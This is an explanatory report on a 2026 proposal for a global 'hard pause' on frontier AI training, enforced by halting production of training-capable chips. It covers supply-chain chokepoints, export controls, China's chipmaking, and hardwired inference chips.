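# The October 2026 report on whether a global pause in frontier AI training is feasible and sustainable

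## What did the report conclude, and what question was it answering?

In October 2026 an interdisciplinary team of researchers reported that a worldwide pause on training new frontier AI models is feasible and sustainable. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and training is the long computation that creates it. The team concluded that the pause could last ten years or more if governments implemented it well. Its length beyond ten years would depend partly on how quickly developers learn to train a model of a given capability with less computation.

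The proposal works by restricting hardware. Developers train frontier models on specialised AI chips, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Under what the team calls a "hard pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They could still make chips that run approved models quickly, as long as the design made those chips practically useless for training new models. People could keep using AI while the most capable models stayed at roughly their current level.

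### The report and its authors

Three members of the team, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the findings in an op-ed for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. They were Barry Eichengreen, an economist who has written widely on the history of the international monetary system; Will Fithian, a statistician; and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who works on logic and the theory of voting. The Mexican newspaper Vanguardia published the Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), on 15 October. Singapore's Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao published the Chinese version, *暂停前沿AI研发可以如何实现* (2026, roughly "How a pause on frontier AI development could be achieved"), on 19 October. The Indian business newspaper Mint also carried the op-ed.

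David Krueger's *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), which Fortune published on 19 November, very probably discusses the same work. Krueger teaches AI at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. The article describes a new paper, co-authored with a multidisciplinary team of 26, on a "hardwired" pause, in which chipmakers stop producing the chips used for training and build "inference-only" chips instead. The op-ed describes the same design, and its Chinese phrase that translates as "hard pause" may be a rendering of "hardwired pause".

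If the two are the same work, at least one of the researchers is a committed campaigner. Krueger wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, and says the team's plan would deliver a pause "without trusting China or tanking the U.S. economy". The op-ed is much more restrained. The headline figure depends on assumptions about future technology, which deserve more scrutiny when some of the people choosing them have a preferred answer, though a researcher's wish for a pause does not make the analysis of chips wrong.

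### Frontier models, training and inference

A ban on training frontier models needs a fixed threshold, because the frontier keeps moving. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 online debate, describes a proposal for governments to ban models that took more computation to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and to leave smaller models alone or regulate them more lightly. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, but an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Its weakness is that training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

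A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model's output is nonsense. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text and has the model predict what comes next. It measures the error, works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

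Inference happens after training, whenever someone uses the model, for example by asking a chatbot a question. The weights stay fixed, and the computation runs only forwards, producing the answer one word fragment at a time. Businesses and the public mostly buy inference, so training could stop without switching off any existing models.

Training takes much more computation than inference. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. Two are used to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. Inference needs only the first two.

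training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

inference operations ≈ 2 × weights × tokens read and written

The round numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the team's work. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, all used at every step, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need roughly 9,500 years, and a hundred thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need about 35 days. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or five seconds of arithmetic on one such chip. Training therefore takes as much computation as 60 billion such answers.

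A developer also can't simply spread the work over a hundred thousand unconnected machines. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips each process their own share of the text and compute their own corrections to the weights. They must combine those corrections before the next step, or their copies of the model drift apart. With a trillion weights, the chips exchange terabytes of data at every step, and a run has many thousands of steps. Training also takes more memory than inference. Alongside each weight, the chips have to store its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, which in a common set-up brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, against one or two for inference. The model in the example would need 16 terabytes instead of one or two. Inference on a model this large takes several chips working together, but training takes a data centre full of them, connected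 by very fast links.

Most of today's AI chips can do both training and inference, which is the difficulty a hard pause has to overcome. The market is already separating the two to some extent. In an interview with Athow and Hale (2026), *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*, the head of the chip company Rebellions argued that training and inference need different chips. Rebellions sells inference chips, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Still, the existence of such companies suggests that buyers would want chips specialised for inference even if nobody were planning a pause. But a hard pause requires chips that cannot practically train models, which is a much stronger condition than being better at inference.

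The idea of freezing development while leaving use alone predates the report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe applications available. The hard pause differs in that it would build the division between development and use into the chips.

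### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the four months before the op-ed appeared, the heads of AI companies began to speak publicly about slowing AI, which had previously been a campaigners' demand. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, in which it warned of recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build more capable versions of itself without human help. Anthropic wrote that this point had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come soon. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, read the report as a call for a worldwide pause. He replied that it deserved to be taken seriously but that a pause was "structurally unlikely".

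In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require, because the world may need "the option to buy time" and currently lacks the means. They did not ask anyone to pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

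Others did ask for a pause that summer. Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had proposed that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary one. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) replied in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that a pause was the wrong solution.

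On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted a coordinated slowdown to give people time to understand the risks of the technology's growing capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), which also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier AI, had come out against slowing down. The companies backing the slowdown were offering to slow themselves and asking the government to make it binding on everyone.

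*Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), which EconoTimes reprinted from The Conversation, asked whether the offer was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

### The two objections

Eichengreen and colleagues begin by noting that Amodei and others have warned of an existential threat from AI, that some people have gone further and called for a pause on training, and that sceptics have two replies.

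One reply is that regulation will not work, and self-regulation least of all. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, said self-regulation would be challenging. The main reason, given in the employees' letter, is that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A promise to train more slowly is also hard for outsiders to check, because a data centre looks the same from the outside whether it is training a model or answering questions.

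The other reply is that a pause, even if possible in principle, would almost certainly fail in practice because the United States and China are each so afraid of falling behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, makes the point more precisely, arguing that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. Mutual restraint would solve this problem, according to the paper, only if each country could respond in time after discovering that the other had secretly gone ahead. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

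A hard pause is meant to answer both replies with one measure. If a company cannot buy training chips, nobody has to trust it not to train models. The same is true of a foreign government, provided that it cannot make the chips itself and has no large hidden stock. A hard pause still requires regulation, but of chips rather than training runs. Somebody has to order the factories to change what they produce, check that they have done so, and deal with the millions of capable chips already in use. The team is betting that a few factories are far easier to supervise than every training run in the world.

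### Possible, lasting, agreed, desirable

People who argue about a pause tend to run together several different claims. In the 2023 debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, the participants all thought AI was dangerous, and yet they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. At least four claims need separating:

- A pause is technically possible: some set of measures would stop frontier training if governments carried it out.
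- It would last: the measures would go on working for years, in spite of better methods and attempts to cheat.
- Governments will agree to it.
- It is desirable: the risks it averts outweigh the benefits it delays.

A person can hold almost any combination of these. In a June blog post, *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea*, Dans (2026) called a pause a good idea that will never happen. His evidence is that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned that development was going too fast, no moratorium or slowdown followed, and countries came no closer to a consensus. That is a fair reason to doubt that governments will agree to a pause, but it doesn't show whether a pause would work if they did, because nobody tried one.

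In a sequel to the September essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The Berkeley argument, if it is right, answers some of these reasons better than others. A pause that bound China would remove much of the worry about authoritarian states. It would still mean forgoing some of AI's benefits, though fewer if existing models stayed in use. The belief that developers can build advanced AI safely is a judgement about alignment research, which facts about chip factories can't settle. Lifland disputes that judgement, arguing that reaching very low risk would take many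 years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China allows without an international deal.

A week later Amodei sounded more open to a joint pause, calling its chances "very low" but adding that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported the same day that Amodei thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last. Amodei preferred other ways to slow AI development, including national regulation and chip export controls. Amodei therefore disagrees most with the Berkeley authors on whether a pause would last.

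Eichengreen and colleagues assert that a pause is possible and would last, but they take no position on whether it is desirable. According to the op-ed's summary line, in translation, it is for policymakers to decide whether to pause, but they should recognise that a pause is feasible and, if properly implemented, very likely sustainable. The "very likely" is slightly more cautious than the body of the piece, which uses "feasible and sustainable" without qualification. Their position is close to Carlsmith's in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), a personal essay by an Anthropic employee. Carlsmith treats "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. One can want that ability without wanting to use it now, which was also the position of the employees who signed the July letter. In the Fortune article, Krueger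 expresses a personal conviction that it should be used now, alongside the account of the team's technical plan.

It is less clear where the question of whether governments will agree fits, because the condition "if properly implemented" assumes an agreement and concerns what would follow from it. Krueger is optimistic about American politics at least, pointing out that 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that polls show support for a pause across party lines. The ballot measures are weak evidence, since a voter can oppose a local data centre because of power bills and have no opinion about frontier training. The polls are more relevant, but they don't show whether the Chinese government would agree to a pause.

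The claim that a pause would last is partly technical and partly political. A pause could fail because training methods improved until a small, hidden stock of chips was enough to produce a new frontier model, or because one of the governments decided to leave, even with no technical change. The Berkeley authors say their ten-year figure depends on training efficiency, which is a technical condition, so a skeptic who expects Washington or Beijing to leave after three years could still accept the figure.

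## Why would controlling a few factories be enough to stop new training chips?

Every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies that nobody can replace quickly, so an order to stop work at any one of several points in the supply chain would cut off most of the world's supply. The hard pause that Eichengreen and colleagues describe relies on this bottleneck. The pause would end production only of training-capable chips, meaning those that a developer could practically use in large numbers to train a frontier model.

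The argument is strong for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, though it is weaker for China, which makes a small but significant share of the world's AI chips.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but pay other companies to make them. Production would be hard to stop at the design stage, because a design is a set of computer files and engineers at many companies can produce one. If the US government ordered Nvidia, the market leader, to stop, its competitors could fill much of the gap within a few years.

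Fabrication is much harder to replace. The factory, or "fab", builds billions of transistors on a disc of silicon in hundreds of steps over about three months, then cuts the disc into chips called dies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on how governments could enforce an international AI agreement. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips, was about 70% in 2025. Samsung and Intel also have advanced fabs and would take TSMC's customers, so if only Taiwan ordered a halt, some production could move to them. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It had its own engineers and access to every machine it wanted, so a newcomer would need longer.

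The most important of those machines prints the circuit patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation, so it can print much finer lines. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and steers it with very smooth mirrors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and only Zeiss, in Germany, makes their optics. ASML produces about 60 machines a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ASML and its partners spent about two decades developing the technology before chipmakers began using it in volume around 2019.

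A finished processor still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with thousands of vertical connections. The stack sits right beside the processor because an AI chip would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make HBM. SK Hynix supplied more than half of the world's HBM in 2025.

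Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one module. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield (the share of products that work). But Intel and several specialist packaging companies have related methods, and the equipment is less exotic than an EUV machine. Server makers put the finished modules into racks and ship them to data centres.

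The times in this table are rough estimates, based on how long comparable projects have taken.

| Stage | Who controls it | Effect of an order to stop | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (largest), AMD, Google, Amazon; United States | Small, as competitors step in | 1–3 years |
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss optics; Netherlands and Germany | Stops expansion, but existing machines keep running | A decade or more |
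| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (almost all), Samsung, Intel; Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Ends the supply of new processors within months | 3–5 years with foreign machines, far longer without |
| HBM | SK Hynix (over half in 2025), Samsung, Micron; South Korea and United States | Ends module production once stocks run out | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (dominant); Taiwan | Ends module production within weeks | 2–4 years |

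Controls on the stage that is hardest to replace would therefore also be the slowest to take effect. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, another forum post, calls the supply chain "hilariously fragile" and points out that European governments could block exports of the machines and the optics. It concedes that this would not stop chip production immediately. TSMC would keep using the machines it has, probably for years, although it would eventually need spare parts and servicing from ASML. A government that wanted to stop production of training chips this year would have to act on fabrication, memory or packaging.

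### The governments that would have to act

Taiwan could in theory end most production alone by ordering TSMC to stop, but South Korea and the United States would have to join to keep Samsung and Intel from taking over the work and to cover all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Netherlands and Germany would matter more as the years passed, by refusing to equip anyone who tried to build a new supply chain. Japan, which produces many of the specialised chemicals and machines, would have a similar role. China would have to stop its own fabs from making the chips.

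The United States has more influence over chip production than its share of the factories suggests, because chip factories everywhere use American equipment and software. In 2020 it extended its export rules to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and TSMC stopped making processors for Huawei. The US government could use the same kind of rule to press a reluctant supplier to join a halt. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that stopping new AI chips would be "simple" and would require little more than monitoring a few key suppliers, most of them in US-allied countries.

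Halting chip production would not be politically simple. TSMC is Taiwan's most valuable company, and many Taiwanese regard the world's dependence on it as protection against a Chinese attack. Taiwan's government would want something in return for weakening that dependence. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that production could be halted today because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, and suppliers of HBM and EUV machines, but they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

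They also compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, among which a production halt is unusual. Six would track chips as factories make them, and only two would cap how many chips the factories make. One of those two, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have a coalition led by the United States and China follow new chips into monitored data centres and halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. Tracking lets the chip industry carry on much as before, but somebody has to watch every new chip for as long as it works. Under a halt, the number of training-capable chips in the world stops growing.

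A partial halt would still need inspectors, who would have to check which chips a factory was making rather than whether it had shut down. TSMC uses the same machines for phone and AI processors, and a hard pause would also let factories make inference chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that phone and AI chips differ enough for monitors to confirm that a factory makes only the permitted kind.

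Inspectors could also track high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comparing the number of stacks that leave the three manufacturers with the number that go into permitted products, much as nuclear inspectors balance the uranium entering and leaving a plant. Nvidia's B300, one of its leading AI chips, carries eight stacks of HBM, so a secret batch of 100,000 similar chips would need 800,000 stacks. Cheating would be much harder than if inspectors checked only the fab, because it would require falsifying records at two companies, often in two countries. The check would work less well if approved inference chips also used large amounts of HBM, since a factory could then hide a modest diversion in its ordinary losses.

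### Export controls only move chips around

Governments already restrict AI chips, mostly by limiting who can buy them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024 it restricted HBM as well. A year after that it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had previously allowed, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Throughout, TSMC made as many AI chips as it could, and the chips Nvidia couldn't sell in China went to customers elsewhere.

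Some AI chips reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with about 140,000 the most likely figure. They typically bought the chips through front companies in other Asian countries. Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which is often legal. *The Closing Window* warns that investigators who rely on financial and supply-chain records may miss smuggled chips, which nobody formally records.

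A production halt would deal with much of this, because smugglers would have no new chips to divert. They could still trade chips made before the halt, at much higher prices, but the stock would be finite. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips can escape control, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If production continued, inspectors would have to keep searching.

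The length of a pause also depends on this difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a pause in which everyone complies but the world's computing power keeps growing. A country that then cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start, even though its models are no closer to the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme can always obtain 1% of the world's AI chips, and that the total doubles every year. After five years, the programme's 1% would equal 32% of the original total. If production had stopped on the first day, the programme would still have 1% of the original total, minus any chips that had broken.

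A big advantage of export controls is that the United States can impose them without China's agreement. But they may also make a later halt harder, because a country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

### China's own chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes most of them. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC uses the previous generation, mostly also from ASML. With these machines, SMIC can print fine patterns only by splitting a layer into several simpler patterns and printing them one after another. Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error.

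Errors are particularly costly on AI chips because the dies are so large. In the simplest model, if defects fall at random on the silicon, then

share of dies without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

A large AI die covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of the dies would be perfect, and with 0.3 only about 9%. These rates are illustrative, and designers rescue many imperfect dies by switching off the broken parts, but they show why SMIC can make a respectable phone chip and still struggle to make large AI chips in quantity. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips to compete with far fewer Nvidia chips, but uses much more electricity.

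Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies that secretly passed them to Huawei. Huawei also stockpiled foreign HBM before the American restrictions took effect. Some of its recent output has therefore drawn on stocks that it can't easily refill. But Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use its own HBM, and the Chinese memory company CXMT has been developing HBM too. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of three HBM producers describes the world market well, but it may soon be wrong about China, if it isn't already.

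The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight export controls, estimated 2026 chip production in Nvidia B300 equivalents. It expected about 6.89 million from the American side, mostly made by TSMC, and between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. The estimate suits the institute's position, since export controls look more effective the less Huawei can make. Huawei's output is also uncertain, as the wide range shows, but it could be several times the upper figure and still be far behind.

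Chinese companies own more computing power than those figures suggest. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them, or about 5.5%, to Chinese owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Chinese total includes imported chips, so it is a poor measure of how many China can make.

For a pause, though, China's share matters less than the number of chips it makes. *The Closing Window* says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. By the institute's low estimate, Huawei alone makes the equivalent of 62,000 B300s a year, so two years of production at that rate would exceed the higher figure. The comparison is rough, since Huawei's weaker chips lose some of their power when so many work together, and Chinese companies need most of them to serve customers. But a halt in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States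 but not China would stop about 98% of production and still leave China able to train frontier models. It would also give China a growing lead, because everyone else would have stopped advancing.

The controlled factories would have to include SMIC's and any others that make Huawei's chips. If China joined the pause, controlling them would be feasible, because advanced fabs are huge and need a steady flow of machines and chemicals, so inspectors would know where they are. China would give up an industry it has spent many years and enormous sums building, but its competitors would give up much more.

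If China refused, the other governments could try to shut its fabs down from outside. SMIC depends on foreign companies for most of its advanced equipment: ASML in the Netherlands for lithography, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The United States already restricts what American companies and engineers may do for advanced Chinese fabs. A complete ban on spare parts and servicing by all three countries would probably reduce China's output over a year or more. The ban would not stop production at once, because SMIC has stockpiled parts and Chinese suppliers can make some replacements. It therefore seems a poor substitute for Chinese participation.

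### How production could spread in ten years

A ten-year pause starting now would last until the end of 2036, and the chip industry will probably be less concentrated by then because governments are paying to spread it out. The United States has subsidised TSMC in Arizona, Samsung in Texas and Intel in several states, and Japan is funding Rapidus, a new company that hopes to start making very advanced chips in 2027. Most of these projects would give inspectors more places to visit but are no great threat to a halt, because they give existing companies more factories in friendly countries and all of them buy their EUV machines from ASML. An independent Chinese supply chain would be a bigger problem, because other countries would lose their leverage over China if it left the agreement.

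China has made some progress towards building its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to get from a prototype to a reliable machine, so even 2030 may be optimistic. But China already knows that EUV lithography is possible, which ASML had to find out, and AI models already in use could also help its engineers. It seems more likely than not that China will have some EUV production of its own before 2036, unless an agreement restricts the machines as well as the chips.

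A more radical possibility is that someone develops a way to make AI chips without giant fabs. *The Closing Window* calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden breakthrough, but weaker evidence that the existing process won't gradually spread to more countries.

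The paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades each by how hard it would be to undo. It rates losing track of new chip production as "difficult" to reverse, the middle of three grades, and continued progress in training methods as "almost impossible". The grades do not measure likelihood, about which the paper is fairly optimistic. It judges that governments would find it considerably easier to keep production concentrated and track new chips than to trace the chips that companies have already sold. According to the paper, geopolitical change and a refusal by some states to accept inspections would make the problem worse. A war over Taiwan, for example, could stop most of the world's AI chip production overnight, and afterwards every major power would want its own supply chain.

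Better training methods would also weaken control of the factories, because the fewer chips a frontier model needs, and the less advanced those chips are, the smaller and simpler a secret fab could be. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years, but would become feasible if the chip requirements fell far enough. They recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. Even if secret fabs became feasible, they would be larger and easier to find than the small data centre that could train a model by then, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to defeat an agreement before hidden factories do.

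## How could factories keep making chips that run AI but cannot train it?

The most reliable way is to build a model's weights permanently into the circuit. Training changes a model's weights, so a chip with fixed weights can run its one model but can't train another. A Canadian start-up has already made such a chip for a small model. Milder restrictions, such as slower links between chips or less memory, would make training more expensive without preventing it, and developers have overcome some of them.

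### What the rule requires

Eichengreen and colleagues define the permitted chips as ones that people could use to run approved models quickly, but not practically to train new frontier models. The summary line of the English version, Eichengreen's *How a pause on frontier AI could work* (2026), calls the banned products "training-capable chips". In Fortune, Krueger calls the plan a "hardwired" pause, which suggests that the preferred design has a model's weights built into the chip. The emphasis on speed also suggests this, because chips with built-in weights are extremely fast.

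An inspector can't apply the word "practically" without a number. One way to supply it, offered here as an illustration, is a training penalty:

training penalty = cost of training a frontier model on the permitted chip ÷ cost on an ordinary training chip

A penalty of 5 would only inconvenience a rich developer, while a penalty of 10,000 would rule out training. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the penalty needs to be, because factories would keep adding permitted chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that growing computing power helps a cheater even when everyone's models have stopped improving, and inference chips with a small penalty would bring that problem back.

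Suppose the world starts with as many inference chips as it has training chips today, and their number doubles every year. With a penalty of 10, the inference chips could do as much training as today's whole stock of training chips in a little over three years. With a penalty of 1,000, this would take ten years. Unless governments also limited the number of inference chips, a ten-year pause would need a penalty in the thousands, even before allowing for better training methods.

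Somebody also has to approve the models. *The Closing Window* describes a regime that permits inference on existing AI systems, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems appeared, inspectors could check that chips ran only "approved, non-dangerous models", and would have to monitor even small groups of chips. If approval means the same thing in a hard pause, the approver would start by listing the models that companies already offer.

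Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have an authority approve training runs before they start. But a list of approved models would be contentious, because the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a list of American models and every company would want its newest model included. Approval would also have to apply to an exact set of weights, since a developer can change a model a great deal without renaming it.

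### What training needs that inference does not

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is why the same chips do both. Take one layer of a model, with a table of weights W and an input x. In inference, the chip calculates only the layer's output:

output = W x

In training, the chip later receives an error signal, e, which measures how a change in that output would have changed the model's error. It then does two more multiplications, where the symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places:

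error signal for the previous layer = Wᵀ e

correction to the weights = e xᵀ

Finally, it subtracts a small multiple of the correction from W. Each of the three multiplications takes about two operations per weight, which gives the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token.

A chip that can calculate W x quickly can usually do the other two multiplications quickly as well. Training's extra arithmetic is a poor basis for a ban, because a developer can make up for a factor of three with more chips or more time. Training and inference differ more in how much memory they need. The table shows the bytes stored per weight in a common form of training and in inference with 8-bit weights.

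| Stored for each weight | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The weight itself | 2 | 1 |
| Its latest correction | 2 | 0 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 0 |
| Two running averages of earlier corrections | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 1 |
| Total for a trillion weights | 16 terabytes | 1 terabyte |

Training needs still more memory to store each layer's inputs until the error signal comes back. Inference also needs some extra memory, to cache the conversation so far.

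The difference in communication between chips is larger. Suppose 100 chips share one copy of a trillion-weight model, each holding ten billion weights. When the model is running, each chip passes its results to the next, at about 32 kilobytes per token. When the model is training, each chip must also combine the corrections to its ten billion weights with those from every other copy of the model. With the usual method, each chip sends about 40 gigabytes per training step.

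### Weights built into the circuit

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced a chip called the HC1 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. An ordinary chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. The HC1 has the weights in its wiring, so it needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest rival.

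The penalty for training a new model is effectively unlimited, because the last step of training, subtracting the correction from W, is physically impossible when W is a pattern of metal. Even a hostile owner with unlimited time and skill couldn't change that with software.

The HC1 is less flexible because each chip can only ever run one model. If a user finds a way to make that model help with a crime, the chip's owner can filter its inputs and outputs but can't retrain it. Taalas also had to compress many of the weights to three bits each, which made the model's answers somewhat worse.

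Size is another difficulty. The HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be, and at the same density a trillion-weight model would fill 125 of them. Engineers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences estimated in 2025 that hardwiring a 120-billion-weight model would cost about $60 million to $120 million before the factory made any chips for sale, even with their method of confining the model to a few layers of wiring so that most of the manufacturing plates could stay the same from one chip to the next. A large AI company could afford this, but a university or small firm that wants to run its own model could not. Taalas has shown that hardwiring works for a small model. Scaling it up to a frontier model still has to be done, and looks more like expensive engineering than a scientific problem.

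The main commercial objection to hardwired chips is that a better model usually comes along within months. A pause would remove that objection, because a chip that ran today's best model several times faster would stay useful for years if no better model were coming. The hard pause would therefore create much of the demand for the chips it depends on.

The HC1 does have some rewritable memory. It can hold adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. Customers can use them to adapt the model to legal or medical work, for example. Adapters also make a small amount of training possible, so a strict rule would limit their size or ban them.

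### Slower links and less memory

Slowing the connections between chips is the most common hardware restriction in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, appearing in five of the eight proposals. The United States tried this in October 2022 with export controls on chips that had both powerful arithmetic and fast links. Nvidia responded by producing the H800 for China, a version of its leading chip with less than half the link speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models when it appeared in December 2024. Its engineers rearranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while they waited for data. By the time V3 came out, the US government had dropped link speed as a test and was restricting chips by their arithmetic instead.

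A limit could be far stricter than that. The illustrative training run in the first section used a hundred thousand chips for 35 days to train a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per step, the run has about 333,000 steps of nine seconds each. With an ordinary data-centre connection of 50 gigabytes per second, each chip sends its 40 gigabytes of corrections in under a second. At one gigabyte per second, sending them would take 40 seconds, and the run would last about five months, between four and five times as long. Inference would hardly slow down, because one gigabyte per second is enough to pass on 30,000 tokens per second, more than each chip in the example could process.

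If the limit were ten times stricter, the training run would take more than four years. But each chip could then pass on only about 3,000 tokens per second, and inference would lose around 85% of its output. Real services would lose more, since they often split each layer among several chips to answer faster, which requires very fast links. So no link speed in this example would stop training without reducing inference output.

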